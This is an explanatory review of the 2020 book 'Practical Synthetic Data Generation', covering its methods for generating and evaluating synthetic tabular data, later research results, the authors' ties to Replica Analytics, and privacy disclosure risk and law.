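# Khaled El Emam, Lucy Mosquera and Richard Hoptroff's "Practical Synthetic Data Generation" (2020)

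## From the first proposals to the 2020 book: the case for synthetic data

*Practical Synthetic Data Generation: Balancing Privacy and the Broad Availability of Data* is a short technical handbook on making artificial datasets that keep the statistical properties of real ones. Khaled El Emam, Lucy Mosquera and Richard Hoptroff wrote it, and O'Reilly Media published it in June 2020. Catalogs list it at 166 or 175 pages. O'Reilly's description addresses data scientists, analysts who want to learn the steps, and business leaders who hope to release a product sooner. Another blurb, in a library record, instead mentions chief technology officers, chief information officers and directors of analytics.

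The book has seven chapters. Chapter 1 covers the reasons for using synthetic data, and chapter 2 covers the decision to adopt it. Chapter 3 introduces how to fit statistical distributions, chapter 4 covers how to measure the usefulness of synthetic data, and chapter 5 describes methods for generating it, up to deep learning. Chapter 6 covers privacy law and the risk of identifying people. Chapter 7 covers practical problems, such as how to handle dates, geography and missing values, and who owns synthetic data.

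### What synthetic data is

Suppose a hospital holds records of its patients' stays, and a researcher elsewhere would like to study them. The hospital can fit a statistical model to the records and then draw new records from the model. Here is an invented example with four records of each kind:

| | Age | Sex | Diagnosis | Nights in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 34 | F | Asthma | 1 |
| Real | 47 | M | Diabetes | 3 |
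| Real | 62 | F | Diabetes | 4 |
| Real | 79 | M | Heart failure | 8 |
| Synthetic | 31 | M | Asthma | 2 |
| Synthetic | 50 | F | Diabetes | 3 |
| Synthetic | 66 | M | Diabetes | 4 |
| Synthetic | 75 | F | Heart failure | 7 |

In both halves the average age is 55.5, the average stay is four nights, and older patients stay longer. No synthetic row copies a real patient. An actual project would use far more records, and the averages would agree only roughly. In the book's first chapter, *Introducing Synthetic Data Generation*, El Emam and colleagues call generating such records "synthesis." They use "utility" to mean how closely an analysis of the synthetic data matches the same analysis of the real data.

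The hospital collected its records to treat people, so training a prediction model on them would be a secondary purpose. The established way to permit such a use is de-identification, in which the hospital alters the real records, for instance by reducing a date of birth to a year, and controls who can access them. A de-identified row still describes a real person, whereas a synthetic row describes nobody in particular unless the model that generated it has overfitted. An overfitted model follows its training records so closely that it can reproduce them, so it might return the record of the 79-year-old man with heart failure, including his eight-night stay.

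The statistician Jerome Reiter, in *Synthetic Data: A Look Back and A Look Forward*, gives a small example of the same problem. In his example, the confidential data has four yes-or-no variables, and only one person has the value 0 on all four. An agency generates synthetic records by sampling the 16 possible combinations with probabilities equal to their observed frequencies. If a record of four zeros appears in the output, an attacker knows that someone in the confidential data has those values.

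### From imputation to machine learning

El Emam and colleagues date the interest in synthetic data to the early 1990s, when statisticians proposed generating it with multiple imputation, a technique for handling missing survey answers. An analyst builds a model from the answers people did give and uses it to fill each gap with a plausible value. The analyst repeats this several times, and the differences between the completed datasets show how uncertain the filled-in values are. El Emam and colleagues write that an imputation model is valid only if its builder knows the intended uses of the data in advance, and that a later analysis based on a different model introduces errors. They say this risk kept people cautious until machine learning provided models that learn the structure of the data without an analyst specifying it beforehand.

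The statistician Donald Rubin made the original proposal in a 1993 discussion piece. As Drechsler and Haensch (2024) recount in *30 Years of Synthetic Data*, Rubin suggested that a statistical agency treat the answers of everyone it had not surveyed as missing data. The agency would impute these answers and publish several random samples from the completed population. Users would analyze each sample separately and combine the results with simple formulas. In the same journal issue, Roderick Little proposed a milder variant in which the agency keeps the surveyed people's records and replaces only some of the values, such as the sensitive ones.

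The book's history broadly matches Rubin's proposal but overstates one point. Rubin had in mind public files that people would use for many kinds of analysis with standard software. The agency did not have to know each analysis in advance, but it did need a model that contained whatever relationships users might look for, and such a model is hard to build for a dataset with hundreds of variables. Machine learning reduces this difficulty but does not remove it. Reiter points out that any relationship absent from the synthesis model will also be absent from the synthetic data, and this is as true of a neural network as of a regression.

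Some US agencies adopted synthetic data without waiting for machine learning. Reiter confirms that statisticians at first generally dismissed the idea as unlikely to see practical use, and another ten years passed before Rubin, Reiter and others had worked out the full methodology. But the US Federal Reserve Board was already replacing risky monetary values in its Survey of Consumer Finances with synthetic ones in 1997. In 2007 the US Census Bureau released a synthetic file that linked a survey of incomes to tax and social security records, with almost all of its more than 600 variables synthesized. According to Drechsler and Haensch, the early applications mostly relied on classical parametric models, which an analyst specifies by hand.

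They also describe a separate line of work in computer science, which the first chapter's history leaves out. One proposal, made several years before Rubin's, was to estimate each variable's distribution separately, draw new values from it, and put them in the same rank order as the old ones, so that the record with the highest income would still have the highest income. The idea attracted little attention until 2006, when differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change the output of a computation, appeared. Researchers in this line mostly wanted data for training machine learning models and seldom worried about valid statistical inference. The book takes its history from the statisticians, but its emphasis on AI projects puts it closer to the computer scientists.

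### Three types, and what to expect of them

El Emam and colleagues divide synthetic data into data generated from real datasets, data generated without them, and a hybrid of the two. They then set out how much utility to expect, depending on what the analyst starts from:

| Starting point | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Real data that is not public | Can be quite high |
| Real data that is public | Can be high, but public data has usually been de-identified or aggregated |
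| An existing model or simulation of a process | As good as the model |
| The analyst's own knowledge | Depends on the analyst's grasp of the field and on how complex the phenomenon is |
| Generic assumptions | Probably low |

The table has no row for hybrids, though chapter 5 has a section on them. Its entries are loosely worded expectations, not measurements, but their ordering is sensible. Low utility is acceptable for some uses. To test whether a program can handle a large volume of transactions, a developer can assume that every variable follows a normal distribution, choose moderate correlations and generate as many rows as the test requires. Data made this way would not help a company predict what its customers will buy.

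### The argument from access

The case for synthetic data starts with the difficulty of getting data to train and validate AI models. El Emam and colleagues cite the US Government Accountability Office and the McKinsey Global Institute on this problem, along with a Deloitte analysis that ranked access to data among the top three challenges for companies adopting AI. Often the data exists but was collected for another purpose. The US health privacy law, HIPAA, and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation both require a legal basis for using data for a secondary purpose. New consent would provide that basis, but asking everyone again is often impractical, and the people who agree differ from those who refuse, which biases the resulting data.

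El Emam, Mosquera and Hoptroff find the alternatives to synthetic data inadequate. Public datasets are a good start, but they often do not match the problem and may miss rare cases. De-identification is difficult for complex records, such as a cancer patient's visits, drugs and laboratory tests. If anyone can download the file, the organization has to alter it heavily to keep the risk of re-identification low, which removes much of its value.

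El Emam, Mosquera and Hoptroff argue that synthetic data avoids these obstacles because it is not identifiable personal data, so privacy regulations do not apply and nobody has to ask for consent again. The legal half of their argument depends entirely on that claim. In a footnote, they add that other governance mechanisms would generally still be necessary. El Emam went further in *Accelerating AI with synthetic data*, an article for the International Association of Privacy Professionals. He wrote that if the model overfits, its output can be personal information, so organizations should check how closely synthetic records map to real people.

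The case for synthetic data is easiest to accept when somebody goes back to the real data before anything important depends on the result. A researcher can try out an idea on synthetic data and apply for the real data only if the idea looks promising, so little effort is lost if it fails. Pharmaceutical companies do something similar with start-ups that want to sell them software. Giving an outsider real patient data usually requires extensive contracting and a security audit, so the company first uses a synthetic clinical trial dataset to see whether the product works at all. El Emam, Mosquera and Hoptroff report that only a small percentage of these evaluations succeed.

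Two examples in the book show how broadly the term "synthetic data" applies. Public Health England released a synthetic version of its cancer registry data, which anyone can download to test hypotheses or check whether a planned study is feasible. The dataset exists to protect privacy, and its value depends on how closely it resembles the registry. In the other example, engineers at the chipmaker NVIDIA wanted to teach a robot to play dominoes, which required many pictures of dominoes in different positions, textures and lighting. No such collection existed, so they generated the pictures with the graphics engine from NVIDIA's gaming platform instead of photographing real dominoes.

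The NVIDIA team, which used synthetic data to train a robot to handle dominoes, had no one's privacy to protect and no real dataset to imitate. Its test was whether the robot could handle real dominoes. Passing that test doesn't show that a synthetic cancer registry is safe or accurate, even though the chapter presents both examples as proof of what synthesis can do. El Emam, Mosquera and Hoptroff do say that they focus on structured data, meaning data in rows and columns, and the registry is the relevant example of that.

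They also cite the US Census Bureau's plan to build a synthetic dataset from the individual records of the 2020 census and compute its published tables from it, which they say arguably demonstrated large-scale adoption. The bureau carried out the plan, at least for the tables that states use to redraw electoral districts. According to its working paper *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (2022), it added random noise to key counts under a form of differential privacy, turned the noisy counts into a file with one record for every person and every housing unit, and tabulated from that file. It kept a few figures exact, including each state's total population, as it explained in *Protecting the Confidentiality of the 2020 Census Redistricting Data* (2021).

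Reiter also counts this as synthetic data. But the protection came from calibrated noise, which most organizations don't add when they fit a model to a table of customers and sample from it, so the census is weaker support for ordinary synthesis than it looks. In early June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered the Census Bureau to stop using noise in any statistical product. The privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines attacked the order in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, and Wang (2026) reported in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* that the bureau might publish less as a result.

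### Choosing synthesis over the alternatives

Chapter 2, *Implementing Data Synthesis*, opens more cautiously than the advocacy that precedes it. The authors say an organization should first decide whether synthesis is the best way to provide access to data, compared with other privacy-enhancing technologies, and they supply a decision framework with criteria and worked examples. They then cover the synthesis process and the organizational structure around it. They recommend that large organizations set up a central unit of specialists to generate data for everyone else and teach them how to use it, though a solo practitioner would have to scale this advice down.

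El Emam made a similar comparison in a shorter O'Reilly publication, *Accelerating AI with Synthetic Data* (2020). Its first chapter, *Defining Synthetic Data*, compares synthesis with two alternatives. De-identification has a good record and clear methods, he writes, but as datasets grow more complex it relies increasingly on controls such as background checks, staff training and encryption, which cost money. Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute on encrypted or split data without showing one another the raw records. El Emam had used it to calculate the infection rate across long-term care homes without revealing the rate in any single home. It suits fixed calculations, but someone has to know the analysis in advance and prove that the protocol is secure, which few people can do. He writes that synthesis takes less manual work than de-identification and does not strictly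 require extra controls on users. El Emam lists no drawback of synthesis in this comparison, though a little later he warns that overfitting can cause privacy problems.

The 62-page report shares much of its wording with the book. It describes two of the book's three types of synthetic data, omitting the hybrid type. It also describes a validation server, which the book's first chapter does not. The analyst does all the work on synthetic data, then submits the finished code to a secure machine that holds the real data. Someone checks the output for anything revealing before the analyst sees it. El Emam expected organizations to begin with exploratory work, move on to validation servers, and eventually trust synthetic data as a substitute for real data.

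A bookseller's record dates the book 2 June 2020, and the report's copyright page gives 3 June as its first release. The notes also suggest that the book was written first. Those in its first chapter include a web page consulted in July 2019, whereas the report cites a survey from March 2020. The report is probably a condensed and lightly updated version of material already written for the book.

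### The authors and Replica Analytics

O'Reilly produced the report in collaboration with NVIDIA, which offers it as a free e-book. The copyright page refers readers to a statement of editorial independence, but NVIDIA is also the company behind the domino example.

El Emam and Mosquera had a more direct interest in synthetic data, since both worked at Replica Analytics, which developed software for generating it. El Emam was its cofounder and director, and Mosquera, a graduate student in statistics at the University of British Columbia, built data generation models there. In 2020 El Emam was also a senior scientist at the research institute of the Children's Hospital of Eastern Ontario and a professor of medicine at the University of Ottawa, and he had founded another company, Privacy Analytics. Hoptroff, a physicist by training, had founded a neural network forecasting company in 1992,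 later brought an atomic wristwatch to market, and by 2020 was selling precise timestamps to financial firms.

Two of the three authors worked for a company that stood to gain if readers chose synthesis. That is a reason to look for outside evidence where they are most confident, as when they write that health data competitions no longer have any compelling reason to stay closed, now that synthetic data is available. It does not make their arguments wrong, and El Emam had spent some fifteen years working on data sharing, including de-identification.

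Replica has changed hands twice since. Aetion, a New York company that analyzes health data for drug makers and regulators, announced its purchase of Replica in January 2022, according to the CHEO Research Institute's *Aetion acquires synthetic data trailblazer Replica Analytics* (2022). El Emam stayed on to run the business as a senior vice president. In 2023 Aetion was recommending the book on its website. The health data company Datavant completed its acquisition of Aetion in July 2025.

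## Generating synthetic data and testing its usefulness: the 2020 methods and later results

Chapter 5, *Methods for Synthesizing Data*, starts with the case where an analyst has no real data and progresses to deep learning. The tests of usefulness come a chapter earlier, in *Evaluating Synthetic Data Utility*, but they are easier to follow after the methods.

### From a formula to a fitted model

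The opening example uses the height and weight of men in the United States. El Emam, Mosquera and Hoptroff take the average height, 175 cm, from the Centers for Disease Control, and put the average weight at 89.7 kg. For illustration, they assume that both are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 5 cm and 10 kg and a correlation of 0.5.

To generate one man, a program can draw two independent numbers, z1 and z2, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and then compute:

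- height = 175 + 5 × z1
- weight = 89.7 + 10 × (0.5 × z1 + 0.866 × z2)

Because z1 appears in both formulas, tall men tend to be heavy. 0.866 is the square root of 1 − 0.5², which keeps the standard deviation of weight at 10 kg. If z1 is 1 and z2 is −1, the man is 180 cm tall and weighs 86.0 kg, so he is taller but slightly lighter than average. Repeating this thousands of times produces a dataset with roughly the averages, spread and correlation the analyst chose. This procedure, called sampling from a multivariate normal distribution, works for any number of variables.

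Real weights don't follow a normal distribution, because very heavy people stretch the upper end. A copula solves this by separating the correlation between variables from the shape of each variable's distribution. The man in the example is at the 84th percentile for height and the 36th for weight. The analyst can keep those percentiles and look up the matching values in any other pair of distributions, including a lopsided one for weight.

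So far the analyst has supplied every number. With a real dataset, the analyst can instead fit a distribution to each column and measure the correlations. But one correlation per pair of variables misses any pattern that holds only for some records. A drug might shorten hospital stays for younger patients and lengthen them for older ones, leaving no overall correlation between the drug and length of stay. Machine learning methods can find such patterns.

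### Sequential trees and neural networks

El Emam's group has worked most with sequential tree synthesis, which generates one variable at a time. For a hospital dataset with age, sex, diagnosis and nights in hospital, it works like this:

1. Draw a set of ages from the distribution of the real ages.
2. Train a decision tree on the real records to predict sex from age, and use it to generate a sex for each synthetic age.
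3. Train another tree to predict diagnosis from age and sex, and use it to generate the diagnoses.
4. Train a last tree to predict nights in hospital from age, sex and diagnosis, and use it to generate the stays.

A decision tree sorts records into groups through a series of questions, such as whether the patient is over 60. Suppose one final group holds four real diabetes patients who stayed in hospital for 3, 4, 4 and 6 nights. A synthetic patient who lands in that group gets one of those four values at random. Using the group's average every time would make the synthetic stays less varied than the real ones. El Emam, Mosquera and Bass (2020) describe this algorithm in *Evaluating Identity Disclosure Risk in Fully Synthetic Health Data*.

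El Emam, Mosquera and Hoptroff used conditional inference trees for the clinical trial data in chapter 4. These trees choose each split with a statistical test, which corrects for the tendency of ordinary trees to favor variables with many possible split points.

The order of the variables matters because each tree can predict a variable only from those before it. If they predict it badly, the error carries forward to later variables. In *Optimizing the synthesis of clinical trial data using sequential trees*, El Emam, Mosquera and Zheng (2021) shuffled the order 1,000 times for each of six cancer trials. On one of their three measures, the quality of the synthetic data varied widely, especially in the trials with more than 200 variables, so they used a search algorithm to find a good order. *Releasing synthetic data from the Avon Longitudinal Study of Parents and Children*, a set of guidelines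 for a British cohort study, also reports that order can matter. It suggests generating the main exposures and outcomes last, though it acknowledges that others recommend generating the most important variables first.

Chapter 5 covers deep learning last. One widely used design, the generative adversarial network (GAN), consists of two neural networks. A generator turns random noise into records, and a discriminator classifies records as real or synthetic. Training adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to cause more of them. Such models usually need a lot of data. El Emam, Mosquera and Zheng argue that trees suit clinical trials better, since a trial may have only a few hundred patients.

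### The tests in chapter 4

El Emam, Mosquera and Hoptroff describe three ways to judge the utility of synthetic data and demonstrate the first two. An analyst can repeat a particular analysis on the real and synthetic datasets, compute general measures of their similarity, or ask experts to tell real records from synthetic ones in a mixed set.

For the repeated analysis, El Emam, Mosquera and Hoptroff used 48,842 US census records from a public repository and built a decision tree to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The tree split first on whether the person was a husband or wife. It then split husbands and wives by education, and everyone else by capital gains, with a cut-off of $7,055.50. The synthetic data produced exactly the same tree and the same importance for every variable.

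The matching trees are a good result but limited evidence that the two datasets are alike. A tree with a few splits summarizes 48,842 records coarsely, so two datasets can differ a great deal and still produce the same tree. The identical importance scores are odd, since fresh random sampling would normally shift them a little. Rounding may explain this, but a generator that copied its training data would also produce a perfect match, and *Practical Synthetic Data Generation* reports no other test on the census data.

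The other tests use two cancer trials. The Hellinger distance compares the distribution of a single variable in the real and synthetic data. For a variable with categories, the standard formula is:

H = √( ½ × Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² )

pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of real and synthetic records in category i. The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the datasets have no category in common. If the real data is half men and half women and the synthetic data is 60% men, the distance is about 0.07. The median distances in the two trials were only 0.01 and 0.02, equivalent to splits of about 51/49 and 53/47 for a variable that should split 50/50.

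The authors then computed the correlation between every pair of variables in each dataset and took the difference. The median difference was 0.03 in both trials. This is only partly reassuring, because most of the thousands of pairs in a trial may be barely related, and a generator that ignored all relationships would still reproduce those weak correlations closely.

The "all models" test addresses this by measuring how well the other variables together predict each one. The analyst takes each variable in turn as the outcome, trains one model on the real data and another on the synthetic data, and compares their accuracy using AUROC. This is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

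| Measure (0 is best) | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Median Hellinger distance | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Median difference in correlation | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Median difference in AUROC | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| Propensity score | About 0.1 | About 0.1 |

El Emam, Mosquera and Hoptroff tested the synthetic-data models on synthetic records and the real-data models on real records. They infer from the AUROC results that models trained on the synthetic data will generally lead to the same conclusions when applied to real data. The test did not measure this, and two models could be equally accurate while relying on different relationships. The book also describes a better test, in which a model trained on synthetic data has to predict real records that the generator never saw, but gives no results for it.

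They also say that their framework weights every variable and model equally, although a given study may depend on only a few. They add that data collected from the same people over time may need other measures.

### Was the synthetic data hard to tell apart?

The last row of the table is much less flattering. To compute it, the analyst mixes real and synthetic records and trains a classifier to separate them. For each record, the classifier returns a propensity score p, the estimated probability that the record is real. The summary figure is the mean squared distance of these scores from 0.5:

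d = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − 0.5)²

The measure is 0 if every record scores 0.5, which means the classifier cannot separate the datasets at all, and 0.25 if every record scores 0 or 1. El Emam, Mosquera and Hoptroff divide this range into five equal levels. They prefer a dataset to fall in the lowest level but accept the second, which ends at 0.1. Both trials scored close to 0.1, and El Emam and his coauthors conclude that the classifier could not "confidently distinguish" real from synthetic records.

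That is too generous. A mean squared distance of 0.1 corresponds to a typical distance of 0.32 from 0.5, as with scores of 0.18 for synthetic records and 0.82 for real ones. If those probabilities are accurate, the classifier is right about 82% of the time. If it instead identified some records with certainty and could not separate the rest, it would still be right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

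El Emam, Mosquera and Zheng used a stricter cut-off of 0.05, which both of the book's trials would fail. The journal received their article on 2 June 2020, the date a bookseller gives for the book, so the book's standard was already looser than the one in the group's own research. The article also shows that the other measures can miss problems that the propensity figure detects. When they generated one trial's variables in order of simplicity, the propensity figure was 0.232, which means a classifier could identify almost every synthetic record. Yet the median Hellinger distance of 0.023 and the AUROC difference of 0.008 both look excellent. With a better order, the propensity figure fell to 0.039 and the other two hardly changed.

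The data can still be useful when the figure is high, because the classifier may have picked up one badly generated variable that nobody plans to analyze. El Emam, Mosquera and Hoptroff suggest another explanation for the mismatch, that different variables may matter in the real and synthetic models while overall accuracy stays the same. That is plausible, but it would mean the synthetic data could mislead a researcher who wants to know which variables matter.

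A low figure can also be misleading. If the synthetic data is an exact copy of the real data, every record appears twice, once with each label, so the best possible score for each record is 0.5 and the dataset gets a perfect 0. It would also get perfect results for distributions, correlations and AUROC. Every test in the chapter rewards copying, even though a copy doesn't protect privacy. El Emam, Mosquera and Zheng therefore programmed their search to treat any figure below 0.05 as good enough, so that it would not keep pushing the synthetic data closer to the original.

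### Later tests by the authors' group

Azizi, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Can synthetic data be a proxy for real clinical trial data?*, repeated a published analysis of 1,543 colon cancer patients. The original researchers had asked whether patients with a blocked bowel at diagnosis fared worse. Azizi and colleagues generated a synthetic version of the data with sequential trees and ran the same code on it. The results are hazard ratios, where 1.56 means that patients with a blockage died at 1.56 times the rate of the others:

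| Outcome | Real data (95% interval) | Synthetic data (95% interval) | Overlap of intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.56 (1.11 to 2.20) | 2.03 (1.44 to 2.87) | 61% |
| Recurrence or death | 1.51 (1.18 to 1.95) | 1.63 (1.26 to 2.10) | 86% |

The synthetic data correctly showed that a blockage is associated with a higher risk of death, but it put the increase at 103% instead of 56%. For one weak relationship, between race and survival without recurrence, the two intervals did not overlap. Azizi and colleagues attributed this to the randomness of synthesis. Replica Analytics partly funded the study and employed two of its authors. A later abstract, *Can synthetic data accurately mimic oncology clinical trials?*, reports that synthetic versions of five more cancer trials also led to the published conclusions, with interval overlaps that included 70%, 94% and 97%.

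An organization usually has to choose a generator before it knows what people will do with the data, so it relies on general measures of how similar the synthetic data is to the real data. In *Utility Metrics for Evaluating Synthetic Health Data Generation Methods*, El Emam, Mosquera and colleagues (2022) tested whether such measures can be used to pick the right generator. They used 30 health datasets and three generators: sequential trees, a GAN and a Bayesian network, which models how variables depend on one another. For each dataset, they ranked the generators by each of six measures. They then compared these rankings with how closely the performance of logistic regression, a standard method for predicting outcomes, on synthetic data matched its performance on real data.

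All six measures did significantly better than chance. The researchers scored them with a statistic that averages 360 for random rankings and reaches 420 for perfect ones. When they judged performance by AUROC, a multivariate Hellinger distance came first with 398, which is well short of perfect and only slightly ahead of two other measures at 396. The propensity measure had 390. The book's Hellinger distance compares one variable at a time, while the multivariate version fits a copula to each dataset and compares the copulas, so it takes correlations into account. The study is therefore evidence for the propensity score, but it doesn't validate the book's variable-by-variable distance.

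The most important later result concerns how many synthetic datasets an analysis needs. In *An evaluation of the replicability of analyses using synthetic health data* (2024), El Emam, Mosquera and colleagues treated three health datasets as whole populations and drew 1,000 samples from each. They trained a tree-based generator and a GAN on every sample and produced 20 synthetic datasets from each generator. They ran logistic regressions on the synthetic data and compared the results with those from the sample and the population.

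A synthetic dataset contains two sources of chance, the original sampling of patients and the random draws of the generator. Ordinary software accounts only for the sampling. The remedy comes from multiple imputation, the technique behind the first proposals for synthetic data. The analyst averages the estimates from m synthetic datasets and computes their variance as:

T = v × (k/n + 1/m)

Here v is the average variance that the software reports, n is the number of real records, and k is the number of records in each synthetic dataset. With one synthetic dataset of the original size, the variance doubles and the confidence interval becomes 41% wider than the software's. With ten such datasets, it is about 5% wider. The k/n term also prevents an analyst from getting a falsely narrow interval by generating ten times as many patients.

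El Emam and colleagues found that sequential trees gave good results on all their measures when at least ten synthetic datasets were combined, and the 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Results from one uncorrected dataset were often poor and could mislead. They recommend that data holders release ten synthetic datasets, advice that the 2020 chapter on utility doesn't give. Azizi and colleagues had analyzed a single dataset without this correction. If the same formula applies to their survival model, their synthetic interval for death would widen from 1.44–2.87 to about 1.25–3.31. It would still exclude 1, so their main conclusion would hold.

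In the same study, the trees did considerably better than the GAN, which gave badly biased estimates on two of the three datasets. The comparison somewhat favored the trees, because the researchers tuned their own tree software and had it handle missing values more completely, while the GAN came from an open-source package and received limited tuning. They also acknowledged that they had worked more with trees.

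### Which generators work best

Researchers have added several kinds of generator since 2020. *Beyond Distributional Fidelity* (2026) lists language models that write out a table's records and, more recently, diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic records step by step. Two variants of one diffusion model, TabSyn, ranked consistently near the top across 26 biomedical datasets in *Anonymization and visualization of health data and biomarkers*. The developers of a fall-risk dataset for hospital patients chose another, TabDiff, as the best balance between usefulness and privacy. In *Anonymized but Useful Synthetic Tabular Health Data*, they report that a model trained on their synthetic data had an F1 score of 0.56 on real test records, against 0.61 for one trained on real data. F1 measures how well a model finds true cases without raising false alarms, and a perfect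 score is 1.

Generating one variable after another has also returned, with neural networks in place of trees. TabularARGN does this and trains on randomly shuffled column orders, so it does not depend on a single fixed order. In *Privacy-Preserving Tabular Synthetic Data Generation Using TabularARGN* (2025), its developers ran it on other researchers' published benchmark and reported that it came first on two of seven measures. It did less well against TabPFN, a network that was pretrained on a huge number of artificial tables and needs no further training on the user's data. *Improving TabPFN's Synthetic Data Generation by Integrating Causal Structure* (2026) compared TabPFN with TabularARGN and four other generators in a simulation, and none of the five beat TabPFN, even though two of the four had the true causal diagram of the simulated data. The simulation was only one artificial setting,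 so it is weak evidence of how the generators would perform on hospital records.

In another recent health comparison, *Evaluating the quality of tabular synthetic data in health care*, Nanevski, Mohebi and colleagues (2026) tested 11 generators on nine datasets, including the census data from the book, using 33 measures. They found no overall winner. Results differed more between datasets than between generators, and the generators that protected privacy best tended to produce less useful data. The researchers ran most combinations only once and mostly used default settings, so small differences mean little. They did not test sequential trees, the book's preferred method, so their results cannot show whether other generators now outperform it.

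The choice of test can also change which generator ranks best. Jiang, Simidjievski and Jamnik (2025), in *TabStruct*, compared 13 generators on 29 datasets and criticized the usual practice of testing how well synthetic data predicts one chosen outcome. Their example is a table of masses, distances and gravitational forces. SMOTE, a simple method that creates records by blending neighboring real ones, did best at predicting one force, but its records violated most of the physical laws connecting the variables. They propose predicting every variable from all the others, which is close to the book's "all models" test.

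Some users want synthetic data to enlarge a small dataset rather than to protect privacy, but repeating real records may be enough for this. In *An Evaluation of Pretrained Generative Models for Augmenting Small Health Data*, Huet-Dastarac, Dankar, El Emam and colleagues (2026) drew samples of 50 and 350 records from 13 health datasets and added synthetic records from seven generators, including sequential trees, a GAN and three language models. The synthetic records improved TabPFN's outcome predictions, but repeating randomly chosen real records improved them about as much.

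## Privacy and law: from the book's 2020 account to the standards of 2026

El Emam, Mosquera and Hoptroff claim that synthetic data is not identifiable personal data. This claim fails if the generator has overfitted, so El Emam called for a "formal privacy assurance" on the output in his article for privacy professionals. He also wanted governance for reasons unrelated to identification, because synthetic data usually keeps the biases of the original and a company can use a model trained on it to make discriminatory decisions.

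The legal claim therefore depends on a measurement, and chapter 6, *Identity Disclosure in Synthetic Data*, is about what to measure.

### What counts as a disclosure

In O'Reilly's table of contents, chapter 6 distinguishes identity, attribute and inferential disclosure, then turns to "meaningful identity disclosure." OpenMined's *Of Legal Tangles and Synthetic Datasets Part 1*, from a series that cites the book, explains the same terms. A small example from a later paper by El Emam, Mosquera and Bass helps to show how they differ. It has a population of eight people, a real sample of five, and five synthetic records. Incomes are in thousands of dollars:

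| Origin | Population | Real sample | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| North African | 95 | 95 | 100 |
| European | 70 | 70 | 110 |
| Japanese | 100, 105, 110 | 100 | 115, 120 |
| Hispanic | 65, 100, 130 | 65, 130 | 65 |

Suppose an adversary knows people's origins and wants to learn their incomes. Only one person in the population is North African, so the adversary can match that person to the North African record, which is identity disclosure. The adversary cannot link either Japanese record to a particular person, but the two records show incomes of $115,000 and $120,000, so the adversary may conclude that any Japanese person in the population earns about that much. This is attribute disclosure, in which the adversary learns about a group without identifying anyone's record. If the two incomes were $60,000 and $120,000, the adversary would have to guess between them, and the disclosure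 would be inferential.

Attribute and inferential disclosure also affect people who were never in the data, such as the two Japanese people outside the sample. OpenMined observes that drawing conclusions about groups is the essence of statistics, and people want synthetic data so that they can do it. The test of meaningful identity disclosure therefore checks whether a record matches a particular person and, if so, how much the adversary gains from the match. The gain is larger if the information is accurate and unusual. If only 10% of women in their early forties have four or more children, the adversary gains more by learning that a woman has four than by learning that she has two.

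In the example, the North African's synthetic income is only $5,000 too high, so El Emam, Mosquera and Bass say the adversary arguably learns something new. The European's is $40,000 too high, so that match reveals nothing true. Even the North African match is a weak case, because an income of $95,000 is not unusual when the sample average is $92,000. The adversary cannot tell which of the two incomes to believe, so a false conclusion may still harm the European.

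### The risk model of November 2020

El Emam, Mosquera and Bass published a formal version of the test later in 2020, after the book had come out. They consider an adversary who starts with a record and looks for its owner, and another who starts with an acquaintance and looks for the record, and they report whichever risk is higher. For the adversary who starts with a record, the risk is:

Risk = (1/n) × Σ (1/F × λ × I × R)

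The sum covers the n real records that trained the generator. F is the number of people in the population who share a record's quasi-identifiers, details an adversary might already know, such as age and zip code. I is 1 if at least one synthetic record has the same quasi-identifiers, and 0 otherwise. R is 1 if the adversary would learn something new from the match, and 0 otherwise. λ lowers the result to account for errors in the data and the difficulty of confirming a match.

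For a categorical variable such as diagnosis, the adversary learns something new if the synthetic value is correct and 1 − p is greater than √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of real records with that value. This simplifies to p < 0.5, so a correct value counts if fewer than half of the real records share it. R is 1 only if at least 5% of the sensitive variables meet their test.

To set λ, the researchers used earlier studies in which about 4% of health data values were wrong and adversaries could confirm only 23% of suspected matches. As a precaution, they moved the result halfway back to 1. This makes λ roughly 0.6, which lowers the risk by about 40%.

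They generated synthetic versions of two datasets with sequential trees:

| Dataset | Records | Risk in real data | Risk in synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington State hospital discharges, 2007 | 64,490 | 0.098 | 0.0197 |
| Canadian COVID-19 cases | 20,045 | 0.034 | 0.0086 |

They set the acceptable limit at 0.09, or about one in eleven, which the European Medicines Agency and Health Canada have suggested for the public release of clinical trial data. Both synthetic datasets are well below this limit, even without the discount, when their risks are about 0.03 and 0.014. The model also fits the one real attack they had for comparison, in which someone tried to find 81 known people in the Washington records and correctly identified eight, a rate of 0.099.

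The results are encouraging, but the risk is an average over all records. An average of 0.02 could mean that every patient faces a 2% risk, or that most face none and a few face a large one. The 5% rule is also lenient for wide datasets. The hospital data had 206 variables, of which nine were quasi-identifiers. If all the others counted as sensitive, the rule would count a disclosure only when an adversary learned at least ten of them, so correctly learning only that a patient had HIV would not count. All three researchers worked for Replica Analytics or owned part of it.

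### Real data going in, synthetic data coming out

Chapter 6 also has headings on the GDPR, HIPAA and the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA). WireWheel's *What Privacy Officers Need to Know About Synthetic Data* reports a conference discussion of the same three laws between El Emam and the privacy lawyer Mike Hintze. Hintze distinguished between using real data to build a generator and using the generator's output.

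Building the generator means processing personal data, so privacy law applies. Hintze thought the GDPR probably would not require consent, because an organization could rely on its "legitimate interests," a legal basis that requires weighing the benefits against the risk to the people concerned. HIPAA lets a hospital use patient records without the patients' permission to create information that does not identify anyone. It gives de-identification as an example, and Hintze argued that synthesis should qualify too. All three laws also let the organization send real data to an outside company for synthesis. According to OpenMined's *Of Legal Tangles and Synthetic Datasets Part 3*, the GDPR requires that company to follow the organization's instructions and return or delete the data afterwards.

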